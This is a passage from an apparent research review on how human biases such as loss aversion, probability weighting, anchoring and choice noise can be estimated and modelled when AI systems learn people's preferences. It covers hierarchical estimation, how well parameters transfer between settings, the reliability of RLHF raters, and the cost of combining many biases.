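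A much larger analysis found similarly poor results for tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and estimated reliability at 0.25 for behavioral tasks and about 0.6 for questionnaires. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, which suggests that the measures disagree mainly because they capture different things. Chapman and colleagues' 0.38 is therefore a fairly good result for a test based on bets.

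If individual scores are poor, traits that are easier to observe, such as age, seem to offer little help in setting λ. Bagaïni and colleagues found that answers to questionnaires about risk are most stable in middle age, but they found no such pattern for behavioral tasks. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, combined seven studies and found a small effect of age on λ. The effect changed sign or disappeared depending on whether they treated age as a number or as a set of categories. Chapman and colleagues found no clear relationship between age and λ in their main estimates. Their best predictor of λ was the score on reasoning tests, which had a correlation of 0.20 with λ and so accounted for 4% of the variation.

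There is even less evidence about differences between countries. The qualitative patterns of prospect theory replicated across 19 countries, but that doesn't mean λ is the same in all of them. Chapman and colleagues cite a British population survey with preferred estimates of λ between 1.21 and 2.41. They also cite an earlier population survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues, in which the median λ ranged from 0.12 to 4.47, depending on the assumptions behind the equation. If assumptions can change λ that much within one set of data, we can learn little about the people in different countries by comparing published values.

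### Estimating the person and the group together

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is the standard compromise between using one λ for everyone and measuring each person separately. It estimates a value for each person but uses data from the rest of the group to make that estimate more stable.

1. Give each person i their own λᵢ, measured on a log scale as θᵢ = ln λᵢ.
2. Assume that the θᵢ follow a bell curve across the group, with an unknown mean μ and an unknown standard deviation τ.
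3. Use the human model, such as the Boltzmann formula with loss aversion, to calculate how probable each person's choices are for any value of θᵢ.
4. Use Bayes' rule to estimate μ, τ and every θᵢ at once.

Software usually carries out the last step by simulation, but a simpler version shows what happens. Let yᵢ be the estimate of θᵢ from a person's own choices, and let s be its standard error. Across the group, the variance of these estimates is about τ² + s², so subtracting s² gives τ². The combined estimate for each person is then:

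θᵢ ≈ k·yᵢ + (1 − k)·μ, where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction k has the same formula as reliability, so the method pulls individual estimates more strongly toward the group mean when they are less reliable.

Chapman and colleagues' cutoffs of 0.57 and 1.23 fit a bell curve centered on λ = 0.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.9 in ln λ. Some of that spread must be measurement error, so suppose the true standard deviation, τ, is 0.7. Suppose also that one person's 20 choices suggest λ = 3, with a standard error of 0.7. With 80 choices, the standard error would be half as large.

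| Number of choices | s | k | Combined estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

With 20 choices, the combined estimate has half the average squared error of an estimate based on either the person's own choices or the group mean alone. The improvement comes from extreme cases. In a group centered on 0.84, an estimate of 3 is more likely to be too high than too low.

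Estimating the group mean from the data matters. The adaptive questionnaire instead used a fixed prior with a mean λ of 2.3. When the same 1,000 adults answered a version with only 10 questions, it classified 47% of them as loss tolerant, compared with 57% in the longer version. Chapman and colleagues think the prior was still pulling some people's estimates above 1 when their λ was just under 1, although the short version also lacked questions with only losses. A hierarchical model would have pulled those estimates toward the center of the participants' own population.

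### Where pooling stops helping

Hierarchical estimation can't produce individual differences that the data don't contain. For a single anchored question, k is about 0.13. If the group's average w is 0.23 and one answer suggests that a user's w is 0.8, the combined estimate is only 0.30. That estimate is sensible, but it is close enough to the average that the modeler could have used 0.23 for everyone with less work.

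The method can also understate the uncertainty about a person whose λ changes. Asking 80 questions in one afternoon makes s small, but the answers measure only that afternoon's λ. If the six-month correlation of 0.38 also holds for ln λ, someone who scores λ = 3 today should score about 1.4, on average, six months later. Repeated sessions are the obvious solution, and *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* concludes that stable scores may require them. A modeler can also let θᵢ drift over time, so that old choices gradually count for less.

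The problem is bigger if the population consists of two distinct groups. Suppose half of people have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 2. The bell curve is centered on λ = 1, with τ = 0.69. A person from the loss-averse half whose choices give a correct estimate of λ = 2, with s = 0.7, gets a combined estimate of 1.4, a value that no one in the population has.

A mixture model handles this better. It replaces the single bell curve with two groups and calculates the probability that the person belongs to each. Here those probabilities would be 0.88 for λ = 2 and 0.12 for λ = 0.5. The learner could then offer a coin flip to win or lose $10, which someone with λ = 0.5 accepts 92% of the time and someone with λ = 2 accepts less than 1% of the time.

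In Chapman and colleagues' data, about half of Americans are on each side of λ = 1, but a third are between 0.57 and 1.23, so the data don't show two such groups. A single wide bell curve is a reasonable starting point if the modeler checks whether it predicts the choices of people at both ends.

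## Does a bias measured in one setting carry over to another?

Most estimates of prospect theory's parameters come from university students choosing between gambles in a laboratory. A preference learner can use them only if they also hold for other people making other choices.

### What 812 estimates have in common

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 sets of parameter estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. It left out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had recently covered it.

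One of the parameters is utility curvature, ρ. A gain of x has a value proportional to x^(1 − ρ), so Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 corresponds to ρ = 0.12. Two more parameters describe how people weight probabilities:

w(p) = E·p^γ / (E·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The elevation, E, raises or lowers the whole curve. The sensitivity, γ, controls how strongly the weight responds to the probability. If both equal 1, the weight is the same as the probability.

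| Parameter | Average | Prediction for a new study of gains | Variation between studies that their recorded features explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, ρ | 0.33 for gains | 95.4% likely to be above 0 | 49.5% |
| Sensitivity, γ | 0.68 | 99.2% likely to be below 1 | 21.5% |
| Elevation, E | 0.98 | Could easily be above or below 1 | 20.9% |

Insensitivity to probabilities (γ below 1) is therefore the only pattern whose direction is nearly certain in advance. At the average values, raising a chance from 40% to 60% increases its weight by only 14 percentage points, while raising it from 0% to 5% increases its weight by 12. Publication bias probably didn't create this pattern. Imai and colleagues found signs of such bias for γ only in a few outlying estimates, and it favored larger values, which make people look more sensitive.

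The size of the effect is much less certain. If the predictions for γ follow a bell curve, a 99.2% chance of being below 1 implies that 95% of new studies would have a γ between about 0.42 and 0.94. A 5% chance would get a weight of 22% at the bottom of that range and 6% at the top. A modeler can safely assume that people are insensitive to stated probabilities, but a single value of γ from the literature could be badly wrong.

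Imai and colleagues recorded many features of each study, including the reward, the participants, the continent and the equations the researchers fitted. These features explain about half of the variation in curvature but only about a fifth of the variation in the two weighting parameters, so most of the variation in γ between studies is still unexplained.

### The same gamble in two formats

The elicitation method, meaning how researchers asked people about the gambles, was the strongest predictor overall. It accounted for 37% of the variation that Imai and colleagues explained in curvature and 36% in sensitivity, but only 9% in elevation.

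In the simplest method, people choose between two gambles. In another common method, they compare one gamble with a list of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switch shows what the gamble is worth to them. Estimates of ρ were 0.25 lower with these lists than with simple choices, and estimates of γ were 0.17 lower.

To see how much this matters, suppose simple choices give ρ = 0.40 and γ = 0.75, and lists give ρ = 0.15 and γ = 0.58. These made-up values lie on either side of the averages and differ by the amounts that Imai and colleagues estimated. With E = 1, they imply the following values for a gamble that pays $100 or nothing:

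| Chance of winning | Value with the parameters from choices | Value with the parameters from lists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50% | $31 | $44 |
| 95% | $84 | $82 |

A person with the first set of parameters would refuse to pay $5 for a 5% chance of $100, while a person with the second set would gladly pay it. The two sets give similar predictions for the 95% chance, so a test using only likely gains would not reveal the difference.

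Results like these count against procedure invariance, the principle that a measured preference shouldn't depend on how researchers elicit it. In prospect theory, ρ and γ describe the person, and the theory has no term for the format of the question. If similar people have different parameters in different formats, the parameters partly describe the format. Tversky and Kahneman's widely used estimates came from lists of sure amounts, so they may not carry over to RLHF, which mostly uses choices between two options.

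Imai and colleagues warn against concluding that the method causes the differences. Researchers who use different methods may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. For example, menus of lotteries seem to raise ρ by 0.30, but 12 of the 22 estimates from menus come from a single paper with an unusual task. Comparisons between studies can also hide a real difference. The average γ was almost the same for gains (0.73) as for losses (0.71), but among studies that measured both, γ was higher for losses in 136 cases and for gains in only 50.

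A better test gives people identical gambles as lists and as simple choices. Bouchouicha and colleagues did this in 2024, and Imai and colleagues say the results support the view that the format itself causes the difference between the two. One possible explanation is that people perceive numbers noisily. For the other methods, we don't yet know whether the method causes the differences.

### Described odds and experienced odds

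The meta-analysis covers only people who were told the odds. In everyday life, people more often learn them from experience, as a driver does when choosing between a short road that sometimes jams and a longer one that never does.

Psychologists study such choices by giving people two unlabeled boxes on a screen. Each click on a box draws one outcome at random, and people can draw as often as they like before making one choice that counts. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues compared this procedure with gambles that were described to people. The table gives the share of people who chose the risky option.

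| Risky option | Sure option | Odds described | Odds experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

People who read the odds chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learned from experience chose as if they gave them too little. This difference is called the description–experience gap. In the second row, for example, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of getting nothing, and most people who read the odds avoided it.

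Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, reanalyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The description-experience gap averaged 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it was much smaller and almost disappeared on one of the two measures.

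The largest cause was that people stopped drawing too early. When one option was safe, people drew a median of 14 times across both boxes. Someone who splits 14 draws evenly has a 48% chance (0.9 to the power 7) of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. In more than a third of all the choices where people decided when to stop, at least one possible outcome had never come up in their draws.

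A modeler who replaced γ = 0.68 with a γ above 1 could reproduce many of these choices, but for the wrong reason, because a person who has never seen the loss of 32 doesn't know that it is possible. If the learner has a record of what the person saw, it can model their beliefs directly, as Evans and colleagues did for the walker who didn't know that a restaurant had closed. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the researchers who first reported the gap mainly described differences in choices and had not measured weighting curves.

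Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained when sampling error was almost zero, and there were signs that people then weighted probabilities differently if one option was safe. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap even without rare outcomes, using risky options with two equally likely outcomes. People who read about such options usually take more risks with losses than with gains, but people who learned from experience did the opposite.

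Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people both read full descriptions of the gambles and saw sample outcomes. The samples added no new information, yet the insensitivity to probabilities disappeared. The 99.2% figure therefore applies to people who have only a description, and would be a poor guide to how a user chooses after watching a system succeed and fail many times.

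### Loss aversion at work

If losses weigh more than gains, an employer should be able to get more work for the same money by changing the wording of a contract. One contract pays $1 for each unit of output. The other starts at $100 and deducts $1 for each unit short of 100. For any output up to 100 units, the two contracts pay the same. But under the second, each extra unit avoids a loss, so a worker who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) should value it like a gain of $2.

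Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, combined 26 experiments on these contracts. On average, the contracts raised productivity by 0.16 standard deviations, but the effect depended heavily on where the experiment took place.

| Type of experiment | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
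| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory-style task in the field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

Loss aversion may not carry over from the laboratory to real jobs, but Ferraro and Tracy think publication bias, which affects small studies most, is at least as likely to explain the difference between laboratory and field results. The median laboratory experiment had 114 participants, compared with 236 in the field. When Ferraro and Tracy adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the laboratory effect fell to 0.02, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.23, so a moderate effect is still possible.

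They then ran a larger laboratory experiment, in which 268 students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones. In one four-minute round, students earned 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. In another, they received $25 in cash at the start and paid back 25 cents for each grid short of 100. They completed 29.3 grids on average under the first contract and 30.2 under the second, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. This is closer to the field average than to the laboratory average.

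The small effect isn't strong evidence that λ is close to 1. Students could press a button to take a 20-second break and earn 30 cents. At the average speed, 20 seconds of work earned about 62 cents, so even a student with λ = 1 had a good reason to keep working. Doubling the value of each grid can't raise output much if a student is already working as fast as possible. Nobody came close to 100 grids, and an earlier study suggests that loss contracts may fail when the target is out of reach. Ferraro and Tracy take no position on whether loss aversion caused the effect they found.

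The students' preferences are also hard to reconcile with the usual theory, which predicts that loss-averse people work harder under a loss contract but prefer to avoid it. After trying both, 66% of the students chose the gain contract for a third round and 22% chose the loss contract. Those who chose the loss contract had completed about 3.5 more grids when facing losses, while everyone else's output hardly changed. Perhaps they knew that they worked too slowly without a threat and chose the loss contract to make themselves work harder. A learner that modeled only λ would treat their choice as evidence that losses didn't bother them.

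Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, so they can't show whether the effect survives long experience. Ferraro and Tracy cite a 2008 study by Erev, Ert and Yechiam that found no loss aversion when people experienced repeated gains and losses. But the students in Schwaiger and colleagues' experiment invested less when they saw their results more often. Those students knew the odds in advance, so the two findings may not conflict. Either way, little evidence supports applying a λ of 2 to people who have learned the outcomes from experience.

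### From laboratory gambles to online gambles

Differences between settings can matter even when the task is nearly the same. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared two collections of choices between gambles. One came from 446 participants in laboratories at two Israeli universities and covered 150 problems. The other came from 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and covered over 13,000 problems.

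Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, then tested each network on both collections. (They first trained the laboratory network on artificial choices from a psychological model, because 150 problems were too few.) The table shows their results, converted to typical errors in percentage points, on problems outside the training data.

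| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Online choices | 14 | 11 |

A network trained on almost ninety times as many problems as the laboratory network had twice as much error when predicting the laboratory choices. If both groups chose in the same way, it should have predicted those choices well. Other kinds of model also did worse on the collection they weren't trained on, so the problem wasn't specific to neural networks.

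In the most informative problems, one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. Anyone who simply wants more money should choose the dominant gamble. The share who did was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers had similar preferences to the laboratory participants but made noisier choices. To test this, they added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. In the version that fitted best, 28% of the workers guessed at random, and for the rest the log odds of each choice were 0.62 times as large, equivalent to multiplying the Boltzmann β by 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, this model predicts that 76% of the online workers would. With two extra parameters,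 it closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the online one.

Both collections record only the share of people who chose each gamble, so they can't show whether some workers always guessed or all of them guessed occasionally. A learner would need to know this to decide whose answers to trust.

The noise parameter β is therefore as hard to carry over as the biases. Suppose a learner is inferring which of two opposite rewards a person has, and 95% of laboratory participants with the first reward would choose A, while 95% of those with the second would choose B. A laboratory participant's choice of A then favors the first reward by 19 to 1. If an online worker made the same choice, the same noise model would give odds of only about 3 to 1. A developer who fitted β to careful students and then hired online raters would treat each answer as much stronger evidence than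 it is.

### People rating AI answers

People who rate chatbot answers usually see no odds and have no money at stake, so the equations for gambles don't obviously apply. Few studies have directly measured classic biases in these ratings. Most of the recent evidence is about whether raters are consistent and how the question they are asked affects their ratings.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings of AI material. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their errors wouldn't average out with more data.

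This doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better. Removing any group of raters can flip a close vote, and someone who answers a hard moral question differently on two days may be more thoughtful than someone who always gives the same answer. Raters who are each consistent can also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

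Ghafouri and colleagues rely on older psychology research for framing and order effects. One classic finding is that people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately. If the same happens with chatbot answers, a developer who combines comparisons with numerical ratings will get contradictory evidence about the same person.

Developers don't have to borrow the size of such effects from old experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and randomizing their order. Suppose raters prefer answer A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log odds are 0.85 and 0. If coming first adds the same amount k to the log odds of either answer, then:

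preference for A + k = 0.85

preference for A − k = 0

Both are therefore about 0.42, and without any order effect, A would win about 60% of the time. This estimate of k comes from the actual raters doing the task, so it doesn't depend on a bias measured in another setting carrying over to this one.

The wording of the question can also change what a preference means. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins ends up better off than someone who keeps their money, but arguably made the worse decision. A rater who is judging decisions may therefore prefer the person who kept their money. A learner that treats this as a judgment of outcomes may infer that the rater doesn't want the prize.

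Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether wording could steer people toward one kind of judgment. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where moves cost points and coins and the destination earned them. Each group saw a different question:

| Question | Intended judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
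| "Which path do you prefer?" | None (control group) | – |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points earned along the path | Small, statistically significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | How close the moves were to the best possible ones | Smaller shift, not significant |

Each group had only nine people, and the significance test treated their individual comparisons as the data, so the result could depend on a few unusual participants. Another version added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. One question in that version was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their answers toward judging the quality of decisions. A developer who rewrites a question to suit a human model therefore needs to check what the new wording does.

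Training people had a stronger effect than rewording the question, but it didn't always carry over. Participants who learned to add up points kept doing so in a new game with different rules, but those who learned to compare moves with the best possible ones showed no sign of doing so in the new game, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

These experiments used paths on a grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between judging outcomes and judging decisions mostly disappears when people compare single chatbot answers. The difference should matter more when people rate an AI agent's work on a long task, where careless steps can lead to a good result by luck.

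Raters may also answer differently because they know they are training a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach an AI the norms they wanted it to have. They also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) for the view that modeling preferences is a form of survey design. A rater who enjoys flattery might still mark it down because they think chatbots shouldn't flatter people. A model fitted to that rater's private choices would predict a high rating, even if it described all their biases correctly.

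## What does it cost to model many biases together?

Suppose a modeler has equations for twenty biases and wants a learner to work out which of them affect a given person. Each bias can be included or left out, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible models. The modeler also has to decide, for each of the 190 pairs of biases, what happens when both act on the same choice.

Instead of comparing a million models, the learner can estimate the twenty parameters of a single model. This model contains all the others, because each parameter has a neutral value that switches its bias off, such as λ = 1 for loss aversion or w = 0 for anchoring. But the learner then needs enough data to estimate all twenty parameters at once, and the modeler still has to specify how the biases combine.

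Each bias also comes in several versions. The prospect theory estimates that Imai and colleagues collected use six weighting functions and three utility functions, or 18 combinations, not counting the rarer forms they excluded. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four rules for turning values into choice probabilities, then fitted all 256 versions to people's choices in 90 pairs of gambles. The best version used a power curve for value, a one-parameter weighting function and the Boltzmann rule. But the best function for one part depended on the functions in the other parts, so a modeler can't safely pick the equation for each bias separately.

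The number of parameters is also not a reliable guide to how flexible a model is. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that two models of risky choice with the same number of parameters can allow very different ranges of behavior.

### The order of the biases

Suppose a mug is worth $10 to its owner, who has just seen a similar one priced at $30. The anchor has a weight of w = 0.25, and loss aversion makes the owner double the value of anything they give up. If the anchor changes what the owner thinks the mug is worth, and loss aversion then doubles that value, the owner asks for:

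2 × (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10) = $30

If the owner doubles the value first, and the anchor then pulls on the asking price, the result is:

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (2 × 10) = $22.50

The first owner refuses an offer of $25 and the second accepts it. The order also matters to a learner that infers the mug's value from the asking price. From a price of $30, it would infer that the mug is worth $10 under the first order and $15 under the second.

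The gap between the two prices is w·A·(λ − 1), where A is the anchor, so it is zero if either bias is absent. Order doesn't matter for some pairs, such as present bias and loss aversion, because both multiply a value. But twenty biases have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and experiments on one bias at a time can't show which order is right.

Even testing whether one bias strengthens another takes many participants. The simplest experiment needs four groups: one with neither bias triggered, one with each, and one with both. The interaction is the difference between one bias's effect when the other is triggered and its effect when the other is not. Its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison with the same total number of people. An interaction as large as the original effect therefore takes four times as many people to detect, and one half as large takes sixteen times as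 many. If 200 people are enough to detect one bias, a half-sized interaction needs 3,200, and separate experiments on all 190 pairs of twenty biases would need 608,000. Varying all twenty biases in one experiment would take far fewer people, if researchers could design one that still resembled an ordinary choice.

### Parameters that trade off

Extra parameters are hard to estimate when two of them explain the same behavior. Suppose Ana and Ben are both indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10. Ana values money linearly but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). Ben has no loss aversion, but he values each extra dollar less than the last, following v(x) = 1 − exp(−0.048x) for both gains and losses.

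| Possible gain | Largest loss Ana will risk | Largest loss Ben will risk |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | $8.00 | $8.90 |
| $20 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $24 | $12.00 | $10.80 |

If Ana's and Ben's choices are at all noisy, it takes many of these coin flips to tell them apart. Yet Ana will risk $50 on a coin flip to win $100, while Ben won't risk more than about $14, however large the prize. Ben is like the person in Rabin's argument about small bets.

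A question without losses separates them more easily. An even chance of $20 is worth $10 to Ana and about $7.70 to Ben, so only Ben would take a sure $9 instead. The modeler still needs questions with losses, because questions without them contain no information about λ.

With the power curve that Tversky and Kahneman used, the overlap can be complete. If gains and losses have the same exponent α, a person is indifferent to a coin flip when the gain is λ^(1/α) times the loss. So λ = 2 with α = 1 and λ = 1.41 with α = 0.5 predict that a person tends to accept and refuse the same coin flips. Letting the exponents differ creates another problem. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011) shows that the theory can then produce loss aversion without its loss aversion parameter. With an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a $100 loss weighs 1.6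 times as much as a $100 gain even at λ = 1.

Researchers check for such problems with a parameter recovery study. They simulate choices from known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and see whether they get the same values back. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, did this for coin flips, using the model:

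log odds of accepting = c + θ·(gain − λ·loss)

Here θ is how strongly the amounts affect the choice, and c is a general willingness to accept bets whatever the amounts. With 100 bets and a true λ of 2.25, the estimate of λ was below 1.99 in 30% of simulations and above 2.62 in another 30%. It varied this much mainly because a high λ (loss aversion) and a low c (inertia) can each explain why someone refuses many bets. Dropping c doesn't solve the problem, because the model then fit significantly worse for 15% to 48% of the real participants, depending on the experiment.

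The paper's title is a little too strong. In a second simulation, with a true λ of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But few people will answer 640 questions to let a system estimate one of their biases. Counting how many bets a person accepts gives a far steadier measure, though Walasek and Stewart warn that the count doesn't carry over to a list of bets with different gains and losses.

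Parameters are also hard to recover accurately in larger models. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) tested models with one to nine parameters that describe how much people care about their own payoffs and other people's. For the best seven-parameter model, the overall correlation between true and recovered values was 0.63, so the estimates captured about 40% of the variation in the true values, even though the same model had generated the simulated choices. With real people, the model would also be wrong in ways the simulation leaves out.

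*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) points out that many researchers avoid the difficulty by estimating only some of prospect theory's parameters or by borrowing values from earlier studies. If a borrowed value is wrong, it distorts the estimates of the other parameters. For example, if a modeler fixed λ at 1 for Ana, her fitted curve would look like Ben's. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that pooling data across people makes individual estimates more reliable. But pooling can't separate two parameters if the questions everyone answered don't distinguish between them.

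### How many large effects can there be?

There is also a mathematical limit on how many strong influences one outcome can have. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, set it out in several theorems, which they named after the idea that a tank full of piranhas will soon contain far fewer of them. The simplest one concerns p causes that are uncorrelated with each other. If each has a correlation of at least τ with the same outcome, then:

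τ ≤ 1/√p

The square of a cause's correlation with an outcome is the share of the outcome's variation that the cause explains. If the causes are uncorrelated with each other, their shares can't add up to more than 100%. Four equally strong causes can therefore each have a correlation of at most 0.5 with the outcome, twenty at most 0.22, and 154, the number of biases in Dimara and colleagues' catalog, at most 0.08.

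The limit is looser if the causes overlap. For p causes to have correlations of at least τ with the outcome, the average correlation between the causes, ignoring sign, must be at least:

(p·τ² − 1) / (p − 1)

Twenty causes could each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome if their average correlation with each other was at least 0.21. Another theorem measures influence as information, so it applies to relationships of any shape. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so at most ten independent causes can each supply a tenth of a bit.

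Tosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1996 experiment in which students walked 13% more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words related to old age. The result later failed to replicate. If it were true, and 100 other unnoticed stimuli had independent effects of the same size, a person's walking speed could easily change by a factor of 1.8 for no apparent reason. Biases can also accumulate in the log odds of a Boltzmann model. If twenty biases each added 0.5 to the log odds in the same direction, they would raise the probability of a choice from about 1% to about 99%.

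There are four possible explanations for this problem: the effects interfere with each other, they are smaller than reported, there are fewer of them, or a few are large and the rest tiny. Interference would make it hard to justify a fixed parameter for each bias, because the size of each effect would depend on which others were present.

The theorems place only limited constraints on bias catalogs, because they apply to influences on a single outcome, while the entries in a catalog concern memories, estimates, explanations and choices. The limit also depends on how much each influence varies. The framing effect in Many Labs, d = 0.60, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 when half of the people see each frame, so at most 12 independent effects of that size could act on one choice. If only 5% of people saw the unusual frame, the correlation would be 0.13 and the maximum would be 59.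 The theorems don't limit the number of biases that never vary, because a constant, such as λ = 1.5 for everyone at all times, has no correlation with anything.

Tosh and colleagues say the theorems don't directly challenge any particular finding. But a modeler who has collected twenty large effects on the same kind of rating can be fairly sure that some are exaggerated, overlap or cancel each other out. A sensible prior would put most effects near zero and allow a few to be large.

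### Many biases in the same people

If biases overlap a great deal, a few numbers per person might replace a long list. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 Americans for 17 biases, including present bias, loss aversion, the gambler's fallacy and three kinds of overconfidence. They repeated the tests three years later to correct for measurement error. The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases, and nobody showed all of them. Careless answers probably raise this count, since most of the questions were hypothetical and a mistake can look like a bias.

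The average correlation between two biases was 0.13, or 0.25 for biases in the same theoretical group. If every pair had a correlation of 0.13, one general tendency toward bias would account for about 18% of the variation in the 17 scores. So some people are slightly more biased than others in general. People with better cognitive skills had less of most biases but more loss aversion, which agrees with the link between λ and reasoning tests in Chapman and colleagues' surveys.

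Factor analysis looks for a smaller set of underlying scores that could produce the correlations among many measures. In their working paper, Stango and Zinman reduced 29 measures, including personality and cognitive skills, to eight factors. In the published version, they reduced 20 measures of biases and standard preferences to four factors, which reflect beliefs, decision quality, discounting, and attitudes to risk. In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022) measured 21 behaviors in 1,000 Americans with money at stake. They found six components and concluded that common theories don't fit all the patterns. Dean and Ortoleva had the same aim in *Is it All Connected*, but used fewer tests and tested students.

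The number of factors clearly depends on what researchers measure and how they do the analysis. Modeling a few factors instead of many biases also saves less than it might seem to. In the working paper, the top four factors explained only 45% of the variation in the 29 measures. And if present bias has a correlation of 0.25 with a related bias, exact data on someone's present bias would reduce the standard deviation of a learner's estimate of the related bias by only 3%.

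The factors also describe how people differ, not how an average person chooses. Two biases can be uncorrelated across people and still affect nearly everyone, so the modeler would need an equation for each, even if there were few factors.

### A few mechanisms instead of a long list

Modeling the causes of the biases is a more promising way to save parameters. If one mechanism produces several biases, the modeler needs fewer equations, and the mechanism determines how the biases combine.

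The most thorough attempt for gambles is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). Erev, Ert and colleagues presented it in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), after studying 14 well-known anomalies of choice in a single experimental design. In their model, a person chooses A over B if:

(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + noise > 0

EV is the person's estimate of an option's average payoff, and S is the average of a few outcomes they imagine. Sometimes people imagine outcomes in proportion to the real odds. At other times they treat all outcomes as equally likely, expect the worst, or consider only whether they would win or lose.

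A 5% chance of $100 has the same average payoff as a sure $5. Someone who imagines the gamble's two outcomes as equally likely will think of the $100 half the time and find the gamble attractive. Someone who imagines three outcomes drawn at the real odds has an 86% chance of never thinking of the $100, so the sure $5 usually looks better. In BEAST, people rely more on the real odds once they get feedback, so the model can explain the description–experience gap without a probability weighting function.

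Variants of BEAST predicted choices in new gambles well. *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk* (Kellen, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) also considers accounts based on sampling, because prospect theory has kept its status despite a growing number of paradoxes that contradict it. But BEAST covers only gambles, so it can't replace the equations for anchoring or present bias. Researchers also chose by hand the short list of tendencies that make up its sampling tools.

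Other researchers start from noisy perception of numbers. Suppose a person perceives an amount x with some random error on a log scale, and allows for this by moving their guess toward a typical amount, m. Their average guess is then:

ln(guess) = k·ln x + (1 − k)·ln m

The fraction k is smaller when perception is noisier, as in the hierarchical estimates of λ. The guess is proportional to x^k, which is Tversky and Kahneman's value curve with exponent k. If the person treats the log odds of a probability the same way, the result is the weighting function that Imai and colleagues use, with sensitivity γ = k, so one mechanism produces two of prospect theory's parameters.

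The mechanism also predicts when the parameters should change. If the true amounts have twice the spread of the errors, k is 0.8. If the errors double because the person is tired or in a hurry, k falls to 0.5. Imai and colleagues think this kind of explanation is the most promising way to account for the variation between studies that prospect theory leaves unexplained. If they are right, a curved value function inferred from someone's choices is partly a perceptual error, and an assistant with accurate numbers shouldn't copy it.

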